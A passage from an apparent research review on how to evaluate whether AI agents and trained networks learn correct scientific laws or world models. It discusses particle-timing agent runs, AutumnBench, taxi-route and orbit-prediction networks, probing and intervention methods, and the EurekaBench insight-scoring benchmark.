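| Formula for the early fraction and correct physics supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly misleading background | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

In the three runs given only the research question, the agents all made the same mistake. Each realised that early light matters, but calculated the share of photons in the first 20 to 25 percent of the event's own time span. At 10 metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that the electron's compact shower produces the sharper start, which is backwards.

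The number of photons explains the difference. At 10 metres, a typical electron event has 114 photons and a typical muon event has 14. If one photon in 50 arrives very late, the electron event has a 90 percent chance of containing at least one late photon, and the muon event has a 25 percent chance. A late photon stretches the time span, so nearly all the other photons fall in the first quarter of it. At 25 metres, both particles leave only about four photons, and the two shares were equal at 0.51.

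These three cases are milder than the label suggests. The agents relied mainly on other observables (skewness, the number of hits and the median arrival time), and all three stated that their methods worked only over a limited range. Their claim that electrons have more early light is also arguably true if "early" means the first quarter of the event, but Eulig reads it as a claim about physical timing, and on that reading it is false.

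With the five compulsory steps, Claude Opus 4.6's runs no longer contained wrong explanations, partly because some agents gave no explanation at all. Three agents resorted to counting photons and one to a statistical classifier, and none of the four explained why its method works. All of them had calculated the early fraction, but with windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which dilute a difference that is clearest at around 1 nanosecond. Two agents in this group correctly described the late light from knocked-out electrons but did not choose the narrow window that this description implies.

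### The misleading background

In the last group, the instructions stated that σ should be larger for muons, which is true at the longer distances, and that more of the electron's light should come early, which is false. They again gave the formula for the early fraction. The agents had to calculate this fraction and σ, choose the best observable and explain it.

All five runs of Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false statement because the data contradicted it. Three of them then chose timing observables that work at every distance with enough photons. They were the only ones to do so among the 15 runs that were not given the correct physics, and their instructions had listed the candidate observables.

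One of the other two agents chose σ after rejecting the false statement. The agent claimed that the geometry of the track spreads the muon's light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although it had measured a σ of only 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, against 6.52 for electrons. It also called the direction of the difference in early fraction unreliable, although it had found a higher early fraction for muons at all three distances. It did not check its own claims as it had checked the statement it was given. Eulig concludes that such agents are reliable tools but not yet reliable co-authors, and that evaluators should score the result, the explanation and the response to contrary evidence separately.

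### How much 28 runs can support

Four cases in 20 are compatible with an underlying rate of 6 to 44 percent, and three in eight with a rate of 9 to 76 percent (95 percent intervals). Even these ranges assume that the runs are alike, but the runs come from four different sets of instructions, and a different mix would have given a different total. The improvement with the five steps, from three cases in five to none, could easily be chance. If the steps made no difference, all three cases would fall in the same group about one time in six.

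One contrast is much firmer. No agent given only the research question used the early fraction with a fixed window as its main observable, while all five agents given its formula and the correct physics did. A split this complete would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The agents could therefore do the calculation but failed to find it from the research question alone.

Eulig claims only that the failure exists, so a few cases are enough if he classified them correctly. He did all the classifying himself. He counts four cases among the eight Gemini runs in the abstract on ICML's website, but three in the full paper. The difference is presumably a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to separate muons from electrons almost completely at 10 metres. Recalculating from the run's own data gives a 56 percent chance of ranking a random muon and a random electron correctly, so the answer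 itself was wrong. Reclassifying one run lowers the rate from 50 to 37.5 percent. Eulig has released the simulated data, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

### Checking a claim at another distance

Eulig proposes a check that needs only the agent's claim. The evaluator uses the explanation to predict which particle should have the larger value at a distance the agent did not use to support it, then compares the prediction with data from that distance. If the predicted direction is wrong, a person reviews the claim before anyone relies on it. This check flags the four runs that defended σ. For the three runs with the stretched time span, he had to recalculate the early fraction, which requires knowing a sound observable in advance. He devised both checks after classifying the runs, so the fact that they caught all seven should not be read as a detection rate.

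The check also needs enough data at the new distance. At 25 metres, with 50 events of about four photons each, even the early fraction comes out in the wrong order in 11 of 26 runs, so the check would reject a correct explanation about two times in five. In one of the four flagged runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanation was that σ is larger for muons, but its own run at 25 metres showed the opposite. When Eulig pooled all the runs, σ was larger for muons at 25 metres too. The reversal that got the run flagged was therefore a fluctuation, although the explanation was still poor because it attributed the spread to the long track.

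For benchmarks, he suggests including a condition where the designer knows that a standard observable fails, and scoring whether the agent discovers the failure before being told. σ at 10 metres would be a suitable case. This version, so far only a proposal, would reward an agent for looking for the limits of its own claim. None of the agents given only the research question did this adequately.

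### Exploring first, with the questions to follow

Eulig's agents were told from the start what to find. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, instead let agents explore an environment without a goal or reward. In their protocol, WorldTest, the agent can reset the environment as often as it likes and chooses when to stop. It is told what type of task will follow but not the details. The evaluator then derives a new environment from the old one, sets a goal in it, and scores only what the agent does there. Because scoring doesn't require reading an explanation or comparing formulas, people and models can take the same test.

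AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small worlds of coloured cells on a grid, most of them 16 by 16. Some imitate growing plants or sandcastles and others resemble board games, and 17 involve chance. Each world comes with three tasks:

- In prediction, the agent watches a recording in which part of the grid is masked, and picks the final content of the masked part from six options.
- In planning, it has to bring part of the grid into a given state, this time without resets.
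- In change detection, one rule of the world changes at some point, and the agent has to name the step at which the change first shows.

The prediction and planning tasks keep the same rules but use new sequences of events, while the change detection task alters a rule. Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online. The 2026 revision of their paper compares these participants with five models from 2025 and, in a later check, with Claude Opus 4.6, which is also no longer current.

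| | Change detection (%) | Prediction (%) | Planning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 22.2 | 27.9 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 | 25.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 |
| Random actions | not scored | 16.7 | 39.9 |

People scored 90.2 percent overall, compared with 39.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 27.5 percent for o3, the best of the five older models. The gap is real, but the scoring method inflates it. Twenty people attempted each task, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, which Warrier and colleagues chose because many online participants make little effort. A puzzle that 15 of the 20 people failed can therefore count as solved, whereas each model had a single attempt.

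Reaching a goal in one of the easier worlds is no evidence that an agent has understood the rules. In the planning results, an agent that presses keys and clicks at random for up to 1,000 steps reaches the goal in 39.9 percent of the worlds on average, more often than any of the five older models. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because the random agent had far more steps than a model would normally use.

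The scores for change detection are also hard to read. If the change happens at step t* and the agent names a later step t, it receives

1.377 / (1 − x · e^(−x)) − 1.178, with x = t/t*.

An agent that names a step twice as late as the true one scores 0.71. For much later steps the score levels off at about 0.2, so an agent that notices nothing can still get that score by naming a very late step, provided the rule has changed by then. No model averaged much more than 0.2, and the averages could come from a few exact answers or from many late guesses.

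### What the models did while exploring

Warrier and colleagues also recorded how people and models explored, which helps to explain the gap. About an eighth of people's actions were resets, and another eighth were pauses to watch without pressing anything. Resets and pauses together made up no more than 7 percent of any model's actions. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. On a scale where 1 means identical repetition, the overlap between the actions before and after a reset was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. Repeating a sequence with one change is an intervention in the strict sense, because it shows what that change does.

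In its notes on one of the worlds, Claude 4 Sonnet recorded that it pressed "right" and a blue cell moved left, then pressed "left" and the cell moved right. It concluded that the controls were reversed, and later that three of the four arrow keys move the cell left. In the test recording, the cell wandered about while nobody pressed anything. The cell probably moves at random, in which case the model had written rules for controls that do nothing. It recorded no step in which it simply waited, though a few pauses would have revealed that the cell moves without any key press.

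Claude 4 Sonnet solved only about a quarter of the tasks, although during exploration it triggered 82.5 percent of the conditional rules in the worlds' programs at least once, compared with 92.5 percent for people. Lack of experience was therefore not the main problem. Within most models, coverage correlated only moderately with scores (0.3 to 0.4). Warrier and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown that resets improve results. Testing this would require making models use resets or preventing people from using them.

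### What else can decide the result

A wrong prediction under new conditions can come from a wrong law or from a mistake in applying the right one. In DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5 had the right inverse-square law but failed because its program mishandled a passage through the centre. For AutumnBench, Warrier and colleagues built an agent that has the true program of every world, yet it scored lower than people on all three tasks. In planning, for example, it searches only ten moves deep. If a language model had received the same scores, an evaluator might have concluded that it did not know the rules.

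Running the true law through the same code and planner shows how much of the failure comes from something other than the law. Eulig's runs with the formula and the correct physics served this purpose. The grading software needs checking too. Chauhan found some agents that predicted well but stated wrong laws, and others that stated correct laws but predicted poorly. He lists errors in reading or grading the answers as one of the problems that would undermine this result.

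A wrong law can also pass. In the world with the outward push, an agent might fit F = 7.87/r − 0.009 · r², in which the push grows with the square of the distance. At distances between 2 and 5, this is within 2 percent of the true force. At a distance of 20, it correctly predicts that the force points outward, so it would pass a test of direction alone, but the force it predicts is more than five times too strong. Measuring the size of the force would rule out this law, though a more flexible one, with another term or two, might get the size right too, at least at that distance.

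An evaluator using a simulated world knows the true law and can calculate where its predictions differ from those of a given rival, but only for rivals that somebody has thought of. Researchers studying nature do not know the true law, so they can only test where the rivals disagree with one another, and they may miss a mistake that all the rivals share.

How much of this effort is worthwhile depends on how people will use the law. Eulig grants that checking results is enough when an application will run under the conditions in which it was validated. For example, a laboratory with enough events can use σ to sort muons from electrons at 20 metres without knowing why it works.

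## Testing what a trained network has learned

An evaluator can ask an agent to state the law it has inferred and compare the answer with the true one. But a network trained directly on data outputs only predictions, such as a planet's next position or a taxi's next turn. Researchers therefore have to use its behaviour or its internal activity to infer what structure it has learned. For one network trained on taxi routes, the two approaches led to opposite conclusions.

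### Street maps from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next turn in Manhattan taxi rides. Each ride consists of an origin, a destination and a list of turns, given as compass directions. The training data did not include the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

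The simplest test is whether the predicted turn is legal, meaning that there is a street in that direction. A network can pass this test without having learned much. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

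They also tried a readout (usually called a probe), a simple formula fitted to estimate some quantity from a trained network's internal activity. It identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues' own test, called compression, is stricter. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is also legal after the other. The compression score measures how consistently the network treats two such routes alike, and a network with a perfect map scores 1. They also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

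| Training routes | Legal next turn (%) | Intersection readable (%) | Compression | Valid routes, no detours (%) | Valid routes, 10% detours (%) | Valid routes, 75% detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 0.10 | 99 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 100 | 92 | 0.05 | 96 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 0.50 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The first two networks found good routes but could hardly handle detours. The network trained on random walks handled them much better and almost always told different intersections apart, but it failed the compression test about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. As a check, they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.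 They concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

### How the inductive bias probe works

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues examined how a network learns new tasks. Many functions fit any small dataset, and a learning system's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to choose among them. A network that has learned the structure of a world should choose functions that depend on that structure.

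In one of their worlds, the lattice, a walker starts at the first of five positions in a row and moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, and RR ends at position 3. The network receives only the moves, so the position is the hidden state, and it determines which moves are legal next.

The evaluator first trains a network to predict the next move, then creates a new task by randomly labelling each position 0 or 1. The evaluator fine-tunes a copy of the network, which means training it further on the new task, using 100 labelled sequences, and records its answers for other sequences. The evaluator repeats this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

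A network that had learned about positions would always give R and RRL the same answer, and would often give R and RR different ones. Write φ(x) for the state that sequence x leads to, and m_D(x) for the network's answer after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)], for pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′),

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)], for pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′),

where P is the share of pairs and datasets for which the answers agree. R-IB measures whether the network respects the state and D-IB whether it distinguishes between states. A network that always answers 1 gets a perfect R-IB, but its D-IB is zero. Since the labels are random, two different positions have the same label half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

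For outputs that are continuous numbers, they measure how well the answer for one input predicts the answer for another:

I(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))].

Here ℓ is the prediction error, E_D averages over the datasets, and h is a rule for converting one answer into the other. For orbits, h leaves the answer unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference, so I is high when the network treats two inputs alike. Vafa and colleagues calculate the same quantity, I*, for an "oracle" that knows the true state. They then average I over all pairs for which I* falls in a given range:

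IB(s₁, s₂) = E[I(x, x′) | s₁ ≤ I*(x, x′) ≤ s₂].

If the network generalises as the oracle does, a plot of these averages against I* follows the diagonal.

Evaluators can use the probe without looking inside the network, and it does not matter how the network encodes the state. But they have to propose the state in advance. A low score shows that the network does not generalise according to that state, but it does not show what the network uses instead.

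### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer on the planets' positions. In systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule repeating the planet's last position, and 100 steps ahead, about 1,000 times smaller.

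In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state. The network often treated orbits with very different states alike, and orbits with similar states differently.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the positions, and the network's arrows for the remaining positions were poor. On a larger set of 10,000 systems, they asked only for the strength of the force and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces given numbers, to the network's answers. For five random samples of answers it returned five different formulas, including

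F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)).

The oracle, which estimated each force from the two most similar known states, led to the correct F ∝ m₁m₂/r² all five times.

The symbolic regression result is good evidence that the network's answers did not follow Newton's law, but not that the network extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample, as Vafa and colleagues infer. Three of the five formulas, including a cosine of a cosine, do not contain the distance and always lie between 0.54 and 1. The force therefore varies by less than a factor of two under them, whereas an inverse-square force varies almost 20,000-fold over the range of orbits in the training data. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the answers follow no clear pattern, it will probably return a different one for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network.

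The comparison with the oracle is also uneven because the oracle received each planet's mass directly. The network could not work out that mass from the positions, since a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, whose motion can reveal both masses, and again got a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁ · e^(−r). In the test with our solar system, they rescaled the forces in each orbit, which removes the masses. Missing mass information therefore cannot explain the whole failure.

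### Boards with the same legal moves

In the lattice, all five types of network always predicted legal moves. Their probe scores were high when the walker had only two positions and fell as Vafa and colleagues added more. With five positions, the transformer scored lowest, with 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. The best network, a recurrent one that updates a running memory with each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

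The board game Othello is a harder case, in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and the state is the whole board. The networks see only the list of moves, and over 99 percent of their top predictions are legal moves. Vafa and colleagues split D-IB by whether two different boards allow the same next moves, to find out what the networks rely on instead of the board.

| Network | R-IB | D-IB, all pairs | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
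|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (recurrent) | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every network was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This makes sense for a network that has learned only to predict moves, since ignoring differences that don't affect the next move barely reduces its accuracy.

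The lattice shows a similar gap, but the gap has another possible explanation there. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves and are also adjacent, so a network that failed to distinguish neighbouring positions would produce the same pattern.

The scores also depend on how much the network learns during the probe. When the number of labelled examples increases from 10 to 500, the Othello transformer's D-IB rises from 0.36 to 0.85 and its R-IB falls from 0.86 to 0.58. All the Othello scores come from 210 ten-move openings that use the same moves in different orders. Vafa and colleagues chose them so that a network couldn't recognise a board from its list of moves alone.

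It is less clear that a good probe score makes a network more useful. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three tasks about the board, such as identifying which colour has more discs. They combined the two probe scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which rises when either score improves. They report that this ratio correlates strongly with success, but they omit the sign of the correlations. When recalculated from their published scores, the correlation with accuracy is negative for all three tasks, and −0.96 for one about the edge of the board, so networks with better ratios tended to do worse. This is largely because one untrained network had an extreme ratio.

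Training the transformer on Othello lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62 and left its R-IB unchanged, but raised its accuracy at identifying which colour has more discs from 75 to 96 percent. The transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

### Changing the network

*From Kepler to Newton* investigates why the orbit network did not learn Newton's force. Liu and colleagues suspected that the cause was how it handled positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code. At the start of training, the codes of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear readout of the coordinates from the codes had an R² of 0.86 (1 would be perfect), and a circular orbit came out as a blurred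 cloud of points.

In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the readout improved with fewer bins V and more training data D, approximately as

1 − R² = 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins thus requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Another remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but small errors build up when it continues an orbit from its own predictions, and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network much more robust. With both changes, it predicted better than the networks with bins for every amount of data Liu and colleagues tried.

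Even so, the network did not become Newtonian until the researchers also restricted how many past positions it could see. They used readouts to look for the force and for measurements of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes.

| Positions the network sees | Readout of the force (R²) | Readout of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to the orbit so far and continue along it, but one given only the current and previous positions has to compute how the path bends at that point, which depends on the force. The network with the longer history made more accurate long-range predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater robustness to noise. Anyone choosing between the two by prediction error would therefore choose the Keplerian network, which fits an ellipse.

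This suggests that the earlier failure was due at least partly to the network's design and not to a general inability of transformers. The bins would have made the force hard to detect. Each is 0.0143 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Over a week, the Sun's gravity shifts the Earth by about 0.0145 units, or roughly one bin, from where its previous motion would have carried it. For a planet ten times as far out, the shift is a hundredth of a bin. In the half of the training data with weekly positions, a network could usually detect the bend in a planet's path only over a long stretch of orbit, so fitting the whole curve was a sensible strategy.

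But the remedy would not work unchanged on the original data. Liu and colleagues used the same star for every orbit, whereas the stars in the original experiment ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The star's mass cannot be worked out from two positions, so a network that saw only two could not predict the next one accurately. The researchers also already knew, when they chose two positions, that Newton's law needs no longer history. They did not test whether their Newtonian network could learn forces from a few examples, which the original experiment required.

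Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, repeated that kind of test with networks that still used bins. One variant predicted each planet's movement relative to its star. During training it also predicted how its internal representation of a planet would change from one moment to the next. The networks learned from 25 known forces per orbit, then predicted the force at the remaining positions. Christou and colleagues scored the direction by its cosine, which is 1 if the predicted direction is exactly right and 0 if it is at a right angle to the true one. The average was 0.544 for the variant and 0.337 for the ordinary network.

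That is still poor, because the force always points straight at the star. When Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass, the improved network's score fell to 0.413, even though the change in mass does not affect the force's direction. These force results come from a single training run of each network.

More accurate forecasts did not always follow the physics more closely either. Planets in these simulations keep the same angular momentum, a measure of their rotation around the star. Adding the extra training task to the network with relative positions cut its average forecast error from 0.203 to 0.140 but increased its drift in angular momentum from 0.454 to 0.727. In another network, which calculated how each pair of bodies moves relative to each other, the same task reduced the drift but more than doubled the forecast error. An evaluation therefore needs to check both the conserved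 quantity and the orbit itself.

### What a readout can show

A readout shows that a network contains information in a form that a simple formula can extract. This can be trivial. For example, Liu and colleagues' networks receive the planet's position as input, so a readout of that position is unimpressive.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this objection into a condition. Suppose the world is in a state w, the network receives the input x, and its internal activity is z. The network contains a model of some feature φ(w) if a simple function g, usually a linear one, gives

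g(z) = φ(w).

A feature read out of a trained network counts as learned only if no equally simple function of the input x gives the same result. Without this condition, the readout may measure what was already in the data. For example, Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of some facts about the world.

The force in Liu and colleagues' network meets this condition, because it is not a linear function of the two positions. However, for short time steps, the next position is approximately

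r(t + Δt) ≈ 2 · r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a · Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees two positions and predicts the next one well has all the other terms of this equation, so the direction and strength of the acceleration follow by subtraction. A readout could recover them even if the network never calculated a force as a separate step. The readout confirms that the network has found the right local rule, but it adds less to the accurate prediction than the name "Newtonian" suggests.

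A failed readout also doesn't prove that something is missing, because the network may encode it in another way. In Othello, readouts give different results depending on whether the discs are labelled by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. A successful readout doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes accordingly. In a network that predicts orbits, they could alter the internal value that is read out as the force and check whether the predicted path bends by the right amount. Liu and colleagues used only readouts.

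### A faithful map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, made such changes to the taxi network trained on random walks. They computed a signature for each intersection by averaging the network's internal activity when the taxi was there and subtracting the overall average. They could then compare the current activity with these signatures to identify 99.6 percent of the intersections at least nine times out of ten.

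Beckmann and colleagues then edited the signature to make the network act as if the taxi were elsewhere. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move from its destination, and T is another intersection one move from the destination, on a different side. They subtracted the signature of X and added that of T. In 93 percent of 200 such cases, the network chose the move that would lead from T to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8 percent of cases when they used the signatures of random intersections. The network evidently uses its record of the taxi's location to choose moves.

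The network also represents the streets, although the evidence is a little weaker. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the signature of one intersection and then gave the network a move, the signature of the correct next intersection grew most in 77 percent of cases. They also found an internal "compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi's moves were still legal, but it could rarely find a distant destination.

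Beckmann and colleagues conclude that a network with a good map can produce routes that imply an absurd one because it loses track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 signatures in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so they overlap. Rides typically started nine moves from their destination in training, but 32 moves away in Vafa and colleagues' test. Late in these longer rides, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and a wrong signature can dominate. The network then chooses a move that would be legal at another intersection. Only 8.5 percent of the test rides contained an illegal move, but a few illegal moves are enough to put false streets on a reconstructed map.

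The compression test is misleading in a similar way. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, the network's internal activity correctly showed that both routes had reached the same intersection, yet the network failed the test in 94 of them. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the two routes, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network's activity still showed the correct location at the end of both routes. A low score can therefore result from a difficult remaining journey rather than a failure to recognise the place.

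Similar signatures for intersections with the same legal moves turned out to be useful. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next move is still legal, and it can often recover its true position from its record of recent positions. The groups that Vafa and colleagues found in Othello may therefore be compatible with a fuller representation of the board, but results from the taxi network can't establish whether the Othello networks have one.

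Beckmann and colleagues' defence also has limits. When they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. Success with detours rose only from 63 to 72 percent, and the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69. Either the added signal was too weak, or losing track of the position does not fully explain the failures.

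The defence also applies only to the network trained on random walks. In the two networks trained on shortest paths, the signatures reliably identified just 13 and 17 percent of the intersections, and almost no rides with detours succeeded. The original verdict seems right for these networks. Yet even in them, Vafa and colleagues' own readout, which was of a different kind, located the taxi in more than 90 percent of cases. A single readout figure is weak evidence of a complete map, because an average over all cases can be high when the network distinguishes the busy intersections but confuses the quiet ones.

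### Containing a structure and using it

A network may contain a structure and still fail to use it on a new task. Vafa and colleagues' experiments with language models probably include an example. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the remaining values without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their answers were poor. These models could surely have stated Newton's law of gravitation if asked, so their failure does not show that they lacked it. They may not have recognised that the law applied, or they may have calculated badly.

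The orbit network's failure is open to a similar doubt. Fine-tuning changes the network while testing it, and a few examples may not be enough to connect a force it already calculates to a new output. To find out whether the network contains the force, a researcher would have to look inside it, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi network. The failure is much stronger evidence that the network won't be useful for other physics problems with little extra data, which is how people hope to use such networks in science.

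The taxi network shows why both questions matter. Its internal map is accurate, but it would still often fail to reach the destination on a long ride with many detours. Beckmann and colleagues improved its navigation by telling it where it was after every move, which required the real street map.

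## Prediction and insight on real research problems

An evaluator who wrote the hidden law, or who has the street map of Manhattan, can check what a system learned against it. Open research problems have no such answer key, so *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) grades an agent's explanation by what else it can explain. The benchmark has 26 problems that human scientists have only partly solved: ten in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics, three each in plasma physics and computer science, two in geophysics and one in chemistry.

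Ten scientists helped choose the problems and write 306 yes-or-no questions about insights. Each question asks whether the agent's mechanism, meaning a candidate law and an account of why it holds, explains or establishes a particular insight. Some questions come from findings in recent human research, some from questions that research left open, and some from the scientists' own ideas. A perfect mechanism would get a yes on every question.

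### From a puzzle to a score

Each problem starts with observations that conflict with current understanding. One concerns ARC, a design for a tokamak, which is a doughnut-shaped fusion reactor. Two models of how heat and particles spread through its plasma agree on how well the plasma keeps its energy, but their predictions of the fusion power differ by a factor of two. The agent has to find out why, using a simulator and a powerful graphics processor, within 1,000 iterations and four hours. It may search the web, but Geng and colleagues block access to the studies the problem is based on.

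The agent submits an explanation, a program that makes predictions, and a log of its experiments. Its instructions mention that another scientist will assess the insights as well as the predictions. Geng and colleagues then apply three measures:

- The scientific constraints are assumptions that specialists in the field take for granted. A mechanism passes only if it contradicts none of them.
- Predictive accuracy is the program's average score on held-out data, where each criterion counts from 0 to 1.
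- The insight score is the share of questions whose answers a judge can derive from the mechanism.

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the constraints and the insights independently. When judging the insights, they may run further simulations but may not change the mechanism. They must answer no if they would have to rely on their own knowledge or if the agent only asserted the conclusion.

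A combined score adds the points for prediction, p_PA, to those for insight, p_SI, and divides by the number of criteria of both kinds:

S = (p_PA + p_SI) / (n_PA + n_SI).

If the mechanism violates any constraint, S is zero. Each problem has about 12 insight questions, so insight carries most of the weight in S, roughly 70 percent judging by the averages for the human reference.

### The Antarctic ice shelf

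An ice shelf is the floating edge of an ice sheet, and it holds back the ice behind it. Under stress, ice creeps like a very thick fluid. Glaciologists usually describe this with Glen's law,

strain rate = A · τⁿ,

where τ is the stress and A depends on temperature. *Learning parameter-dependent shear viscosity from data* (2025) follows the common practice of setting n to 3. Doubling the stress then makes the ice deform eight times as fast, so its effective viscosity, which is proportional to stress divided by strain rate, falls to a quarter.

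The EurekaBench problem is based on *Deep learning the flow law of Antarctic ice shelves*, in which Wang, Lai and colleagues (2025) checked the law against real shelves. They trained a neural network to match measurements of the ice's velocity and thickness while obeying the equations of motion. The method infers the viscosity without assuming how it depends on the strain rate (*Physics-Informed Machine Learning On Polar Ice*, 2024). Where the shelf is under compression, close to the line where the ice starts to float, the flow law's exponent was between 1 and 3. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a composite law, which adds up several processes and depends on grain size. Where the shelf stretches, the ice resists flow more in some directions than in others. This stretching zone makes up most of the shelf's area, according to an earlier abstract, *Accessing ice effective viscosity using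 physics-informed deep learning* (Yongji and Lai, 2023).

A simplified composite law shows what a good fit would miss. Suppose that, in suitable units, the strain rate is τ + τ³, where τ is the stress and each term represents a separate process. The single power law 2τ² stays within 2.5 percent of this rate between stresses of 0.8 and 1.25, but is 40 percent too low at a stress of 3. Suppose also that only the first process speeds up when the grains are smaller. The power law can't predict the effect of smaller grains, because its exponent of 2 comes from fitting both processes together and matches neither.

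For the ice shelf, Geng and colleagues ask nine insight questions, which cover why squeezed and stretched ice behave differently, how direction affects the ice's stiffness, and what measurements are needed to work out its viscosity. An agent could fit a separate exponent for each zone, predict well in both, and still get no credit on the question of why the zones differ.

In the benchmark, the agent writes its own solver for the flow of the ice and can change the flow law, the shape of the shelf and the conditions at its edges. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, compared several laws this way. One law, in which resistance depends on the direction of flow, stalled at an error about 20 times that of a law that ignores direction. The agent traced the problem to places where the ice hardly moves, so its direction of flow is poorly defined. It tried two repairs that both worked, but rejected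 one because it would have silently dropped terms from the equations. If the agent had judged the law by its error alone, it would have discarded it for a purely numerical reason. Geng and colleagues print this hard-to-follow passage of the log as an example of an unclear explanation, but its reasoning is careful.

### Equal predictions, unequal insight

Geng and colleagues ran seven models at their highest reasoning effort. The human reference is the current state of human work on each problem.

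| Agent | Predictive accuracy (%) | Insight (%) | Problems with a violated constraint (of 26) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 15 | 29.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4 | 29.4 | 10 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9 | 36.2 | 15 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9 | 25.9 | 17 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7 | 26.9 | 16 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9 | 24.4 | 15 | 14.6 |
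| Kimi K3 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 16 | 12.9 |
| Human reference | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0 | 63.7 |

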